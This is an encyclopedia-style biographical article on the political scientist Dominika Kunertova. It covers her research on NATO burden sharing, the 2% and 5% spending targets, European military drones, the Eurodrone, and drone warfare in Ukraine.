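# Dominika Kunertova: career and research on NATO, drones and military technology

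## Education and doctoral research on how NATO allies share costs

Dominika Kunertova is a political scientist from Slovakia who writes about military drones and the politics of NATO. She has worked on NATO's staff and at research centres in Denmark and Switzerland, and held a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center in 2025–2026. According to her Belfer Center page, she took a BA in political science at Comenius University in Bratislava, an MA in international relations at Charles University in Prague and a PhD in political science at the Université de Montréal.

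In Montréal, Kunertova worked on burden sharing, which is how the members of an alliance divide the costs, forces and risks of common defence. She later studied drones and autonomy. A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, controlled remotely by a person or partly by its own software. Autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a function, such as navigation or target selection, without a human directing it at that moment.

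NATO's founding treaty of 1949 commits its members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but it contains no rule for dividing the costs. In NATO's phrase, costs lie where they fall, meaning that each government pays for its own forces and has to judge for itself how much is enough. The best-known explanation of why allies quarrel about this comes from economists, who treat security as a public good. Once the alliance deters an attacker, every member is safe, including those that paid little, so each government has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding. Large countries, with more to protect, end up paying more than their share. Kivimäki (2019), in *Power, Contribution and Dependence in NATO Burden Sharing*, lists such models going back to Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser in 1966.

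Kunertova studied what decision-makers thought was a fair share of NATO's costs. In a working paper, Kunertova (2015) explained Canada's early contributions partly by its position as a middle power and partly by what its officials meant by "fair share" and "burden". *The Canadian politics of fair-share* (2017) applies the same approach to the alliance's first debates on cost-sharing, from 1949 to 1952.

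### What Canadian officials thought was right

Kunertova gives the most developed version of the argument in *The Ethics of Burden Sharing* (2018), where she thanks Frédéric Mérand as her doctoral supervisor. The article covers Louis St. Laurent's Liberal government (1948–1957) and draws on memos, minutes and cabinet papers in Library and Archives Canada, as well as published diplomatic documents and ministers' speeches. Canada was the only ally besides the United States to give Western Europe free military aid, and it had to divide its defence budget between two continents.

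Kunertova adapted her method from "theory-as-thought", which Jarrod Hayes and Patrick James proposed in 2014. Scholars normally use a theory of international relations to explain a government's behaviour from the outside. Hayes and James assume that policymakers themselves reason along the lines of these theories, so a researcher can search their papers for "discursive markers", words and phrases that roughly match a theory's key concepts. Kunertova narrowed the search to moral reasoning and sorted it into four kinds of ethics, each pairing a family of moral philosophy with a theory of international relations.

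| Ethics | Moral philosophy | Theory of international relations | Why an ally should contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Deontology: duties and rules come first | Liberalism: law and institutions can restrain rivalry between states | It signed the treaty, and free riding is wrong |
| Utilitarian | Consequentialism: results decide what is right | Liberalism | The contribution does the most good for the common defence |
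| Prudence | Consequentialism | Realism: states must look after themselves | The contribution makes the country itself more secure |
| Communitarian | Relational ethics: responsibilities come from relationships | Constructivism: shared norms and identities shape what states want | It owes something to like-minded allies |

Kunertova finds that officials discussed how the alliance as a whole should divide its costs in terms of duty, fairness and community. They thought richer countries should pay more. Canada's Department of External Affairs told the prime minister in 1949 that Americans should not complain "if they have to pay the price of empire". Escott Reid, a senior official in that department, had already suggested fixing a percentage of the allies' combined national income and dividing the sum according to each country's means. He compared the problem to measuring the burden of public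 spending on people of different incomes. These arguments would have had Canada pay less than the United States, but Canada also agreed to contribute more than its proportion of national income to NATO's common budgets, because its officials accepted that Washington was already bearing so much of the real cost of rearmament.

The reasoning changed when the same officials turned to what Canada itself should provide. Kunertova works through three cases.

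Canada's mutual aid programme gave European allies equipment and aircrew training at a cost of about $300 million a year. Officials expected it to support employment at home, keep Canadian aircraft factories busy and earn political credit, and they hoped it would spare them from sending troops. They also used it in bargaining to get the United States to buy military goods in Canada. General Charles Foulkes, chairman of the Chiefs of Staff, later complained that recipients sometimes did not know where the equipment had come from. Kunertova classes the reasoning behind the programme as utilitarian, with some prudence.

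The radar lines across northern Canada produced a similar mixture. The United States paid two thirds of the cost of the first, the Pinetree Line, and Canada paid one third. Canada then chose to pay for all of a second, the Mid-Canada Line, largely because this was the cheaper way to keep its self-respect while limiting its part in a far more ambitious American project in the Arctic.

Canadian discussion of the troops sent to Europe invoked obligation and community, where Kunertova's general pattern would lead one to expect talk of results. In October 1951 the Canadian parliament approved sending a brigade group and eleven fighter squadrons. Officials privately doubted that this was money well spent, and Foulkes wrote in 1955 that the brigade did not improve NATO's military position at all. Yet the forces became the most expensive item in the defence budget, and when the government had to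 save money that year, it cut mutual aid by two thirds and left the troops in place. In public, ministers and diplomats spoke of "solemn obligations" to friends in Europe.

Kunertova describes a "split discourse" in which officials judged Canada's contributions mainly by their consequences but spoke of allied sharing in terms of obligation and community. She thinks this helps explain why the dispute over burden sharing persists, since a government that chooses its contributions for their usefulness has no reason to expect the total to be fair. She suggests that NATO committees should talk more about the tangible benefits of contributing and less about duty.

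The finding seems broadly right for the material she uses. However, much of the communitarian language about troops comes from speeches, while the doubts come from internal papers, so part of the split may reflect the difference between what officials say publicly and privately. That cannot explain the whole split, because officials also argued about fairness in memos they never expected the public to read. The sorting also depends on one reader's judgement, and the resulting table uses crosses and doesn't count how often each kind of reasoning occurs.

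It is less clear how much this weakens the economic theory. Kunertova points out that the Canadian government considered free riding unacceptable and tried to work out a just division of costs, which most economic and realist accounts would not predict. But economists model what states pay, and a government can sincerely disapprove of free riding and still pay less than it could. Several of the motives behind mutual aid, such as jobs and export orders, are also national benefits of the kind an economist would look for. Canada was a leading contributor in these years, so it is a poor guide to how reluctant allies reasoned. The archives do show that officials cared enough about fairness to accept some cost for it.

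### The case against a single number

Kunertova had already applied the historical argument to a current dispute over defence spending. In 2006 NATO's defence ministers adopted a guideline that each member should spend 2% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. At their summit in Wales in 2014, after Russia's annexation of Crimea, the allies' leaders promised to "aim to move towards" that figure within a decade and to put at least 20% of their defence spending into major equipment. In the journal *European Security*, Kunertova (2017) grants that the 2% pledge is simple but argues that it is neither fair nor effective.

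Her evidence is again archival, consisting of documents that the allies discussed in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, and Canadian reports of those private debates. She interprets them using the theory of taxation, in which people can be charged according to the benefit they receive or their ability to pay. She argues that the early allies settled on ability to pay because their military capabilities, which include equipment, trained people and organisation, were so different in kind. Some Canadians suggested treating contributions like club dues, with no adjustment for a member's means, but their government never adopted that position.

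The allies agreed on the principle but not on a formula, and they argued about what to count. The Americans, for instance, wanted host countries to contribute the necessary land, while a British compromise made land one of the shared costs. NATO's Financial and Economic Board was still producing interim reports on the "equitable distribution of defence burdens" in August 1951. Kunertova concludes that the allies held back from a single formula because no simple numerical rule could be both fair and effective. In 1952 they set up the Annual Review, in which governments compared their forces and defence programmes every year and looked for ways to strengthen the alliance as a whole. She recommends that the alliance today likewise focus less on formal shares and more on what it can do with its forces.

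Kunertova's argument usefully corrects the idea that NATO has always measured contributions by percentages. As a criticism of NATO's current practice, it needs some qualification, because the 2% figure was never the only measure in use. According to NATO (2017), planners also consider the proportion of each country's forces that it can deploy and sustain, progress on agreed capability targets, and the troops, ships and aircraft that allies send on operations. Kunertova is mainly criticising the public debate, which focuses on the percentage and neglects the other measures.

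There is also evidence that planners can learn more from the percentage than Kunertova allows. *Transatlantic Burden-Sharing* (Defence-in-Depth, 2017) found a strong relationship between what allies spend, overall and on equipment, and how much of their forces they can later deploy and sustain. If that holds, spending is a crude but informative early sign of capability.

Kivimäki accepts most of Kunertova's criticism, agreeing that a rule that compares only one kind of contribution pushes every country to contribute in the same way, when specialisation would serve the alliance better. Kivimäki still rejects her conclusion, because "how much is enough?" is a question about quantity and needs a number for an answer, however complicated the formula behind it. The number depends heavily on which spending is counted. In Kivimäki's figures, the United States accounted for about 45% of the allies'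 combined GDP, so it paid too much judged by its share of their national defence spending (more than half) and too little judged by its share of NATO's common budget (22%). Kunertova could fairly cite the same figures in her own support, but she does not offer a way to settle a dispute between two governments that each believe they are doing enough, which is the practical use of a number.

### The 2022 proposals and the 5% target

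Kunertova returned to the question with several co-authors in *NATO burden-sharing* (McGerty, Kunertova, Sargeant and colleagues, 2022), after a seminar at the US Military Academy on NATO's next strategy document. In the long run, they want allies to specialise in particular weapons and capabilities, do more inexpensive but influential work such as advisory missions, and adopt more flexible command arrangements with partners outside NATO. In the short run, they would keep the Wales pledge but balance it across "Cash, Capabilities, and Contributions", meaning roughly what allies spend, what forces they have and what they actually do for the alliance. They would also give governments until 2030 to meet the existing spending benchmarks in full, about six years longer than the Wales summit had allowed. This is a milder position than the one Kunertova took in 2017.

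Two years later, Lawrence (2024) supported part of the diagnosis in *Burden Sharing*, finding that the allies still conducted the public debate largely in financial terms. Lawrence urged Europeans to do more in every area and to reframe the argument.

Most allies reached 2% of GDP before the 2030 deadline. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports that four allies spent at least 3.5% in 2025 and another 24 spent more than 2%, though 12 of those only just did so. Czechia, Slovenia and Albania fell short. In NATO's annual report, which Al-Monitor (2026) covered in March, Secretary General Mark Rutte had written that all allies reported spending at least 2%. Those earlier figures were based on plans, while the ICDS figures are based on actual spending. Kunertova had warned about this gap in a note to her 2017 article, where she wrote that money a government earmarks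 for defence does not always get spent on it.

NATO also kept using percentages. In the declaration from their June 2025 summit in The Hague, the allies committed to investing 5% of GDP a year by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence and meeting NATO's capability targets. Up to 1.5% can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry. Each government must submit annual plans showing a credible path to the 3.5%, and the allies will review the arrangement in 2029. OSW's *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025) describes the target as a response to demands from the US president, Donald Trump. Spain obtained an exemption, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

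Governments have so far not followed Kunertova's advice against a headline number, and the allies responded to a dispute over one percentage by adopting a much larger one. The declaration does include some of what she asked for. It ties the 3.5% to capability targets, and the 2029 review will take updated targets into account, which is somewhat like the flexibility she admired in the 1950s arrangements. The new rule has the same weakness on fairness as the old one because it sets the same percentage for poorer and richer allies, whereas Canadian officials in the 1950s thought income per head should count.

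European allies and Canada raised defence spending from 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025, with an increase of nearly 20% in real terms in the last year, according to NATO (2026). It is hard to say how much of this rise the targets caused. Kunertova noted in 2017 that the increases up to then owed more to the Russian threat than to the pledge, and the 2026 estimates fit that view reasonably well. ICDS expects five countries to exceed 3.5% this year, and all of them except Greece border Russia (Poland and the three Baltic states). Pressure from Washington presumably matters too, but the spending figures alone don't show how much of the rise is due to it and how much to the Russian threat.

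They also don't show whether the money is buying the right things, which was her main concern. Every ally except Norway is expected to meet the 20% equipment guideline in 2026. In the same assessment, ICDS counts the cancellations of the Future Combat Air System, a joint European fighter project, and Germany's F-126 frigate as setbacks for Europe's capabilities.

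## NATO posts, Denmark and the first years at ETH Zurich

Kunertova's doctoral work was about how much each NATO ally should contribute. According to her Atlantic Council biography, she worked on capability development (the forces NATO needs) at the alliance's Brussels headquarters and, as an international staff member, on strategic foresight (what it may need in future) at Allied Command Transformation in Norfolk, Virginia. The biography doesn't date these posts or make their order clear, but she held both before moving to Zurich in June 2020.

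In capability development, NATO planners identify the capabilities needed for the tasks that governments want the alliance to be ready for, compare them with what allies already have, and give each government targets for filling the gaps. Staff also help groups of allies buy or develop equipment jointly. This process measures burden sharing in forces, an approach Kunertova had recommended in 2017 as more useful than arguing about percentages.

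Allied Command Transformation, in Norfolk, is one of NATO's two strategic commands. The other runs operations, while this one prepares the alliance for future operations through training, experiments and work on doctrine, the agreed principles for how forces fight. Its foresight staff look for long-term trends, including in technology, and study what they would mean for armed forces in 10 to 20 years.

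### Mapping Europe's military drones

Kunertova began publishing on drones during a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies, where she researched military uncrewed systems and taught graduate courses in European security policy. In 2019 the center published her 76-page study, *Military Drones in Europe*.

The study probably grew out of a project that the University of Southern Denmark ran with Denmark's defence ministry and defence industry association. The country's 2018 defence agreement had called for a "drone force" for a new army brigade. The researchers were to tell Danish firms about openings in the European market and tell the ministry about other countries' plans.

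Kunertova compared seventeen European countries across advanced, tactical and small drones. Advanced drones are large aircraft that can fly for a day or more, such as the American Reaper. Tactical drones support army units over shorter distances, and small drones can be carried by soldiers. She grouped the countries into "drone clubs" by how they bought drones and which partners they worked with.

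She found that military drones were still spreading in Europe, but countries differed widely in what they could do with them. No advanced drone of European design had reached full operational capability, the point at which a force can use it as intended. NATO and the EU helped the technology spread by funding projects and bringing governments together, and commercial firms made the market for smaller drones more active. She expected future competition to focus on autonomy, swarms, drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft, and defences against drones.

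In a later handbook chapter, *Europe's Military Drone Problem*, Kunertova examines the reasons for Europe's difficulty. She starts from theories that the spread of a weapon depends on whether a country's industry can build it and whether its armed forces can organise themselves to use it. NATO and the EU help with both, but she still calls the spread of advanced drones in Europe "paltry". She largely blames governments' divergent strategic needs and the constraints of their defence industries, which led them to different technical solutions.

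The political part of this explanation seems stronger. Europe's larger countries are rich and already build combat aircraft, so a lack of capacity can't account for twenty years without an advanced drone of their own. European governments agreed that they wanted a drone but disagreed about which one. Kunertova had found a similar pattern in NATO's early archives, where allies agreed that costs should be fair but couldn't agree on a formula.

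### ETH Zurich and the "drone age"

In June 2020 Kunertova joined the Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zurich as a senior researcher in its Global Security Team. The center researches, teaches and consults on Swiss and international security policy, according to a profile from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes. She worked on emerging and disruptive technologies, NATO's term for new technologies, such as artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, that may change how armed forces operate. Much of her writing there was in policy briefs a few pages long, which reach officials more easily than journal articles do but leave little room for the kind of evidence she had used in her work on Canada.

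Kunertova kept working on her earlier subjects for a time. *Theorising cooperation and conflict in Euro-Russian relations* (2020), which she wrote with Frédéric Mérand and Magdalena Dembinska, introduced a set of studies of Estonia, Kaliningrad and Moldova between 1991 and 2016. In several cases, patterns of cooperation and conflict developed largely independently of the wider strategic contest between Russia and the West.

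Her first large project at ETH, "The Vulnerabilities of the Drone Age", had begun in Denmark. It had a grant of 380,000 Danish kroner (about €51,000) from the NATO Science for Peace and Security Programme, which funds joint research by NATO members and partner countries such as Switzerland. The University of Southern Denmark credits Kunertova with helping to develop the project as a postdoctoral researcher. James Rogers, a war studies scholar at the university, became NATO country director. Michael Haas was originally going to coordinate ETH's contribution, with Kunertova on the organising committee. But the CSS profile lists her as partner country director, responsible for the Swiss side of the work, for 2020–21, so she presumably took over from him. According to her biography in *Embracing Drone Diversity*, she later won further NATO grants for research on drone warfare, autonomy and artificial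 intelligence.

The project aimed to help NATO develop doctrine against hostile drones. Macquarie University, another participant, said the organisers planned to bring together academics, technologists and military officers. *The Vulnerabilities of the Drone Age* (Rogers and Kunertova, 2022) draws on three such workshops to describe how drones were reaching hostile states and armed groups, and the threats this posed to NATO members and partners. It distinguishes established threats from issues likely to emerge by 2035.

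The phrase "drone age" refers to a period in the history of drone warfare. In the first drone age, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, debate centred on American strikes, the CIA's drone programme, remote pilots and civilian deaths. Rogers (2021) argued in *Future Threats* that a second had since begun, in which military drones and armed commercial ones had spread so widely that states and non-state groups competed with NATO for control of the air. A possible third age would involve autonomous drones, swarms and domestic drone attacks. The handbook that contains Kunertova's chapter on Europe uses the same division, with a question mark after the third age.

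The scheme is useful for teaching, but its periods are defined by different criteria. The second age differs from the first in who has drones, while the third depends mostly on what the drones can do without a person directing them. These changes can happen at the same time, and the American strikes continued after the Islamic State began modifying hobby drones.

Later events have supported the project's warning. Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, and EU institutions then took up plans for a "drone wall", a network of sensors and defences along the eastern border. Small states near Russia are now gaining real operational independence in counter-drone defence, according to *Unity or Fragmentation?* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). It is much harder to tell whether the project's ten-page report affected NATO's doctrine. The timing was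 also unfavourable, since most of the two-year project preceded the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the report appeared only four months afterwards.

### Military robots and hypersonic missiles

In 2021 Kunertova wrote two CSS briefs about weapons that she thought attracted exaggerated expectations. *From Robots to Warbots* (October 2021) distinguishes unarmed military robots from autonomous weapons. She argued that unarmed robots had already proved their worth because they add to what armed forces can do and lack the physical limits of the human body. Armies use them, for instance, to dispose of bombs or scout ahead. She was more doubtful about machines that could kill without human direction. She wrote that "no military robot can lift the fog of war", that fully autonomous systems still lay in the future despite long efforts to build them, and that many people questioned whether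 they were desirable at all.

"The fog of war", an expression associated with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, refers to the uncertainty in which commanders have to act. This uncertainty is a particular difficulty for autonomous weapons. Software that selects targets has to distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or a fighting soldier from a surrendering one, using sensors that the enemy is trying to deceive, and giving the machine more freedom to act does not improve its information.

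The part of the brief about feasibility quickly became outdated. The Cipher Brief's *Drone swarms* describes a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine has begun deploying swarms of drones that use artificial intelligence. The claim about the fog of war has lasted better, partly because it is so hard to disprove. Autonomous drones could be very effective and still leave commanders uncertain about what is happening, so their success would not prove Kunertova wrong or show that her point matters much to an army deciding whether to buy them.

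The other brief, *Weaponized and Overhyped* (2021), covers hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles have reached such speeds for decades, but they follow a largely predictable arc after their engines stop. A hypersonic glider rides up on a rocket and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere, and a hypersonic cruise missile flies under its own power. The defender may not know the target until the last moment.

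Kunertova wrote that these weapons were on course to change "strategic stability parameters" by the middle of the decade. Strategic stability means that nuclear powers see no advantage in striking first. A missile with an unpredictable target could weaken it, because a government might fear losing its weapons or leaders before it could respond. But she called the size of the effect a "known unknown" and considered the technology overhyped.

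Her scepticism about hypersonic missiles has proved more accurate than her timetable. European Security & Defence's *Mach beyond the technical edge of hypersonic missiles* (2025) lists only three of the weapons it surveys as in service: China's DF-17 and Russia's Zircon and Avangard. Russia has also fired the Kinzhal at Ukraine, though a 19FortyFive article classes it as an air-launched manoeuvring ballistic missile. The 19FortyFive article also reports that all three Russian systems have had trouble in testing, limited success in combat, or both.

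Other analysts reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *Ukraine and the Kinzhal* argues that reactions to Russian and Chinese gliders were exaggerated and that Russia had not tested its own often. It also points out that China's July 2021 test relied partly on an old idea, a weapon that enters orbit before coming down on its target. *New precision strike weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War* traces how observers came to treat hypersonic missiles as fairly normal weapons after Russia used them, and advises analysts to moderate their forecasts.

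Kunertova wrote *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War* (2024) with Stephen Herzog, a nuclear arms control specialist who had also worked at CSS. They found that Russian threats and propaganda had created myths around hypersonic weapons whose military use was unclear. Her criticism thus shifted from the technology to the governments that promote it, a subject she returned to in later research.

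None of this fully tests the forecast about strategic stability. Russia has used these missiles with conventional warheads against Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, so the war shows how well they hit targets and get past air defences but much less about how Washington or Beijing would behave in a nuclear crisis.

### The Eurodrone

Kunertova's 2021 writing on European drone projects contains her most specific predictions, and recent events are directly relevant to them. Germany, France, Italy and Spain set out to develop the Eurodrone together, a large surveillance drone that can also carry weapons. Airbus leads the industrial work. The project was supposed to end Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers for such aircraft.

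In *European Drone Clubs Stall Strategic Autonomy* (2021), Kunertova pointed out that only five European countries operated advanced drones and that all these drones were American or Israeli. Strategic autonomy here means Europe's ability to defend itself without relying too heavily on outsiders. She wrote that there was no European alternative because governments wanted different things from a drone and their defence companies were rivals. She wanted governments to agree on their strategic requirements first and to break up the competing drone clubs, which she said had turned efficient multinational cooperation "into an oxymoron".

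She was blunter in *The Future of the Global Drone Market Will Not Be 'Made in Europe'* (2021). The EU had given the Eurodrone new funding that summer, but she argued that the money would not keep it from becoming obsolete. Large drones were spreading worldwide and becoming more varied and more heavily armed while Europeans were still "muddling through" development.

Five years later the Eurodrone is still in development and the partnership is in trouble. In June 2026 France and Germany abandoned their joint fighter after the companies failed to agree, according to Euronews' *France and Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). Within days ntv's *Airbus und Dassault sollen auch bei Drohnenprojekt streiten* (2026) described a dispute between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault over the drone as well. Singsit's *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone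 project* (2026) reports that Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, then accused Airbus of trying to push his company out.

In November hartpunkt's *MALE RPAS* (2026) reported that Germany would have to pay about €800 million more. Karaiosifidis (2026) reports in *Eurodrone* that the Bundestag's budget committee approved €291.3 million for 2027 that the government's first draft had not included, and raised the commitments for later years by €507.6 million to €1.16 billion. The official reasons are design improvements and a change in how the partners divide the cost. Karaiosifidis thinks the change in cost-sharing is probably due to France's decision to reduce its part, which 24 Kanal's *800 мільйонів євро* (2026) describes as a complete withdrawal.

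The quarrel between Airbus and Dassault is the sort of industrial rivalry that Kunertova described. It doesn't explain everything, because ntv apparently traces the trouble to French budget cuts, and a shortage of money was not one of her two reasons. The causes may be connected, though the available reporting doesn't settle this. A government that has to save will tend to cut the equipment it needs least, which would bring the problem back to her other reason, divergent requirements.

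Her prediction of obsolescence is harder to judge while the aircraft is unfinished. In 2021 she based it mainly on foreign competition and European delay. The war in Ukraine has since added a stronger reason. The European Parliament's research service notes that large drones flying at high altitude are vulnerable to fighters and surface-to-air missiles (EPRS, 2025). Kunertova later wrote that Europeans were buying drones "for the wars of yesterday". A large drone could still be useful for watching the sea or a border in peacetime, but that is a narrower job than the one that justified the Eurodrone as a step towards strategic autonomy.

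## Research on drones in the war in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Kunertova could test her views on drones against a large conventional war. Both sides flew drones in great numbers, and neither controlled the sky. Her first of four main texts on the war was a short article in October 2022 for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. Two journal articles followed in 2023, one in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the other, *Drones Have Boots*, in *Contemporary Security Policy*. *Learning the Right Lessons* appeared in the *Ukrainian Analytical Digest* in 2025.

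In the Bulletin article, Kunertova (2023) argues that whether drones are "game changers" depends on the game. Large drones extend air power and need airspace where nobody can shoot them down. Small or single-use drones work more like scouts or ammunition, and can be useful even when neither side controls the air.

### Iranian drones and what they cost

In autumn 2022 Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies up to 2,000 km and explodes on its target. In just over a week in October, Russian attacks knocked out about 30% of Ukraine's power stations. In *Iranian kamikaze drones can inflict serious damage*, an article for The Conversation, Kunertova argued that calling these drones game changers would overstate their importance. They were slow, depended on Russian intelligence to find targets, and steered by civilian satellite navigation, which defenders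 can jam. Ukraine claimed to have shot down more than 80% of those sent against Kyiv that week. She expected soldiers in armoured vehicles to keep doing most of the fighting. But she also thought the Shahed's range in effect gave Russia a new front, far behind the real one, and that the attacks wore down morale.

Kunertova made a stronger claim in the Bulletin a few months later, writing that low-tech drones like these would have no major military impact on the war. She had called the Shahed a loitering munition, a single-use attack drone that can wait over an area and explodes when it hits its target. In a note to the Bulletin article, she acknowledged recent analyses that found the Shahed does not search for targets and behaves more like a cruise missile with a propeller.

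The verdict on the drones' military effect now looks too firm. In *Embracing Drone Diversity* (April 2025), Kunertova describes Russia as using such drones to expose, disrupt and exhaust Ukraine's defences, which is a military effect even if few drones reach a target. The Bulletin article had already noted that the drones were draining Ukraine's limited stock of air defence missiles.

Russia can accept heavy losses because the drones are cheap. Kunertova gives a price of roughly $20,000 for a Shahed and $1 million for a standard cruise missile. She does not combine these prices with the interception rate, but if Ukraine stops 80% of the drones, Russia has to launch five to get one through, at a cost of $100,000, a tenth of the price of one missile. The missile carries a much larger warhead than the Shahed's 50 kg of explosive, which reduces the drone's advantage. But Ukraine can intercept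 cruise missiles too, so each one that arrives costs Russia more than $1 million on average.

The result also depends heavily on the price of the drone. Carleton University's *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) cites CSIS estimates of about $200,000 for an imported Shahed and $35,000 for one made in Russia. At the same interception rate, the cost per drone that got through would be $1 million for imported drones and $175,000 for Russian-made ones. If the $200,000 estimate is right, the Shaheds that Kunertova wrote about in 2022 had little or no price advantage over a cruise missile, and Russia gained that advantage only when it built its own.

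Kunertova argued that firing interceptors worth millions at cheap drones was unaffordable, and that defences had to cost less than the drones they shoot down. She mentioned combining anti-aircraft guns with compact radars and lasers as one option. In 2025 Ukraine met her condition in another way, with inexpensive interceptor drones. *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, describes these as a large new category of drones that fly at more than 300 km/h, well above the Shahed's 185 km/h.

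### Weight classes and control of the air

To explain why drones had such different effects, Kunertova starts from NATO's three classes, which go by maximum take-off weight.

| NATO class | Maximum take-off weight | Role in Ukraine, according to the 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| I | Under 150 kg | Scouting, directing artillery and dropping grenades, often with hobby drones such as the DJI Mavic |
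| II | 150–600 kg | Tactical drones, less prominent in the war |
| III | Over 600 kg | Surveillance and missile strikes, most famously with the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 |

She discusses loitering munitions separately because armies use them up like ammunition.

A TB2 drone is the size of a small aeroplane, costs about $2 million and flies at an altitude of around 7 km. Its main strength is that it can watch an area for many hours and strike when a target appears. This works if the enemy cannot reach it. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan gained control of the air early, and its TB2s stayed beyond the range of Armenia's short- and medium-range defences. Over Ukraine, where both armies had working air defences, long flights exposed the drone to missiles and jamming, and each loss was expensive to replace.

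This explanation fits the early months of the war less well. Modern War Institute's *Seven initial drone warfare lessons from Ukraine* observed that much of Ukraine's TB2 fleet was still intact after more than two months, although sceptics had expected an advanced military to deal with such drones quickly. In her 2025 paper, Kunertova writes that TB2s initially halted Russian convoys but soon became easy targets, after which Ukraine used them only for short reconnaissance flights. Her explanation held in the end, but control of the air is a matter of degree and can change within months. A large drone may do a lot of damage before the defences catch up.

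Small drones operate in what Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco call the air littoral, the lower airspace between ground forces and high-flying aircraft. Kunertova's 2023 article puts its upper limit at about 3 km and her 2025 paper at about 5 km. She argued in 2023 that the drones' most important job there was helping artillery. A small drone with a live camera can find a target, relay its position to the guns and show where the shells land so that the crew can correct their aim. Kunertova cites Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, who found that the time from spotting a target to firing on it fell from about half an hour to three to five minutes, which gives a vehicle less time to drive away.

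Operators of small drones are also much closer to the fighting. *Threat in the sky* (Goudarzi, 2023), a Bulletin interview in which Kunertova took part, explains that operators of large drones are sometimes thousands of kilometres from the war, while Ukrainian foot soldiers fly small ones from two to ten kilometres away and understand what is happening on the ground.

By 2025 Kunertova had refined her idea of control. She wrote that drones let an army occupy airspace without controlling it, by filling it with so many sensors, decoys and bombs that neither side can gain a lasting advantage. Other observers still think one side can win the contest for airspace locally. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2025) described dominance at low altitude as almost critical at the front.

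Later Russian operations also blur her distinction between drones as air power and drones as ammunition, because cheap single-use drones began to do some of the work of an air force even though neither side controlled the air. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* describes how Russia adapted small tactical drones to hit supply routes and other targets behind Ukraine's front line. Such attacks, known as interdiction, are traditionally a job for aircraft. According to the institute, neither side had previously managed them with crewed aircraft or drones, because air defences and jamming were too strong.

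### Export controls

Kunertova warned that export controls were falling behind. The main international arrangement is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which member governments coordinate limits on sales of missiles and drones. In her account, it restricts only drones that can fly at least 300 km and carry at least 500 kg of explosives, so it did not cover most armed drones in Ukraine. Those thresholds define the regime's strictest category. A second, looser category, which would include the Shahed, covers drones with a range of 300 km and a smaller payload, and governments decide on their sale case by case. Her general point holds for small battlefield drones, whose range is too short for either category.

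Her more important argument is that customs officers can check that a shipment of parts matches its paperwork, but cannot really verify who will use the parts or for what. Investigators found an Austrian Rotax engine, designed for small civilian aircraft, in the first Iranian Mohajer-6 that Ukraine brought down. The problem became more pressing when Russia later began producing its own Shaheds, because a limit on the sale of finished drones does not stop a country from assembling them at home. Iran is not a member of the regime in any case.

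### Evolution or revolution?

In the Bulletin article, Kunertova described the change that small drones had brought to spotting and scouting as "evolutionary, not revolutionary", because drones in the 1960s had already directed artillery, acted as decoys and carried out surveillance, though on a much smaller scale. She also argued that drones were "a necessary, but not sufficient, capability" for victory, and that the number of soldiers dying in firefights confirmed that combat was still mainly between people.

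The claim about firefights no longer holds. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that small drones carrying explosives cause around 80% of battlefield casualties. A year earlier, Re: Russia (2025) cited estimates, including RUSI's, that drones accounted for up to 70% of Russian losses of personnel and equipment. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) estimates that drones engaged 80–85% of front-line targets, which is a different measure because an attack on a target does not always kill or wound anyone. These are all rough wartime estimates, but they indicate that drones now do most of the damage at the front.

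Much of the change came from first-person-view (FPV) drones, which developed out of racing drones. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and steers the drone, with an explosive attached, into a vehicle or trench. Kunertova's 2025 paper puts their cost at under $500, compared with about $600 for a basic American mortar round, and reports that heavy jamming could reduce their strike rate to between 30% and 50%. Armies have since countered jamming by controlling some drones through a long optical fibre instead of by radio. In 2023 Kunertova had mostly described drones that helped artillery kill, but two years later drones were doing much of the killing themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Drones in Modern Warfare*, published in 2026, likewise finds that drones went from passive scouts to active combatants, contrary to early assessments.

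Some analysts call drone warfare in Ukraine a revolution, including Peterson (2026) in *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War*, a paper for the US Irregular Warfare Center. Bremer and Grieco had argued before the invasion that large numbers of small, cheap, lethal systems in the air littoral would probably determine who wins future wars between advanced militaries. Casualty figures and changes in how armies move support their argument. Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) traces how drones became the principal combat asset at the front while both armies relied less on artillery and armour. This shift also counts against Kunertova's 2022 expectation about soldiers in armoured vehicles.

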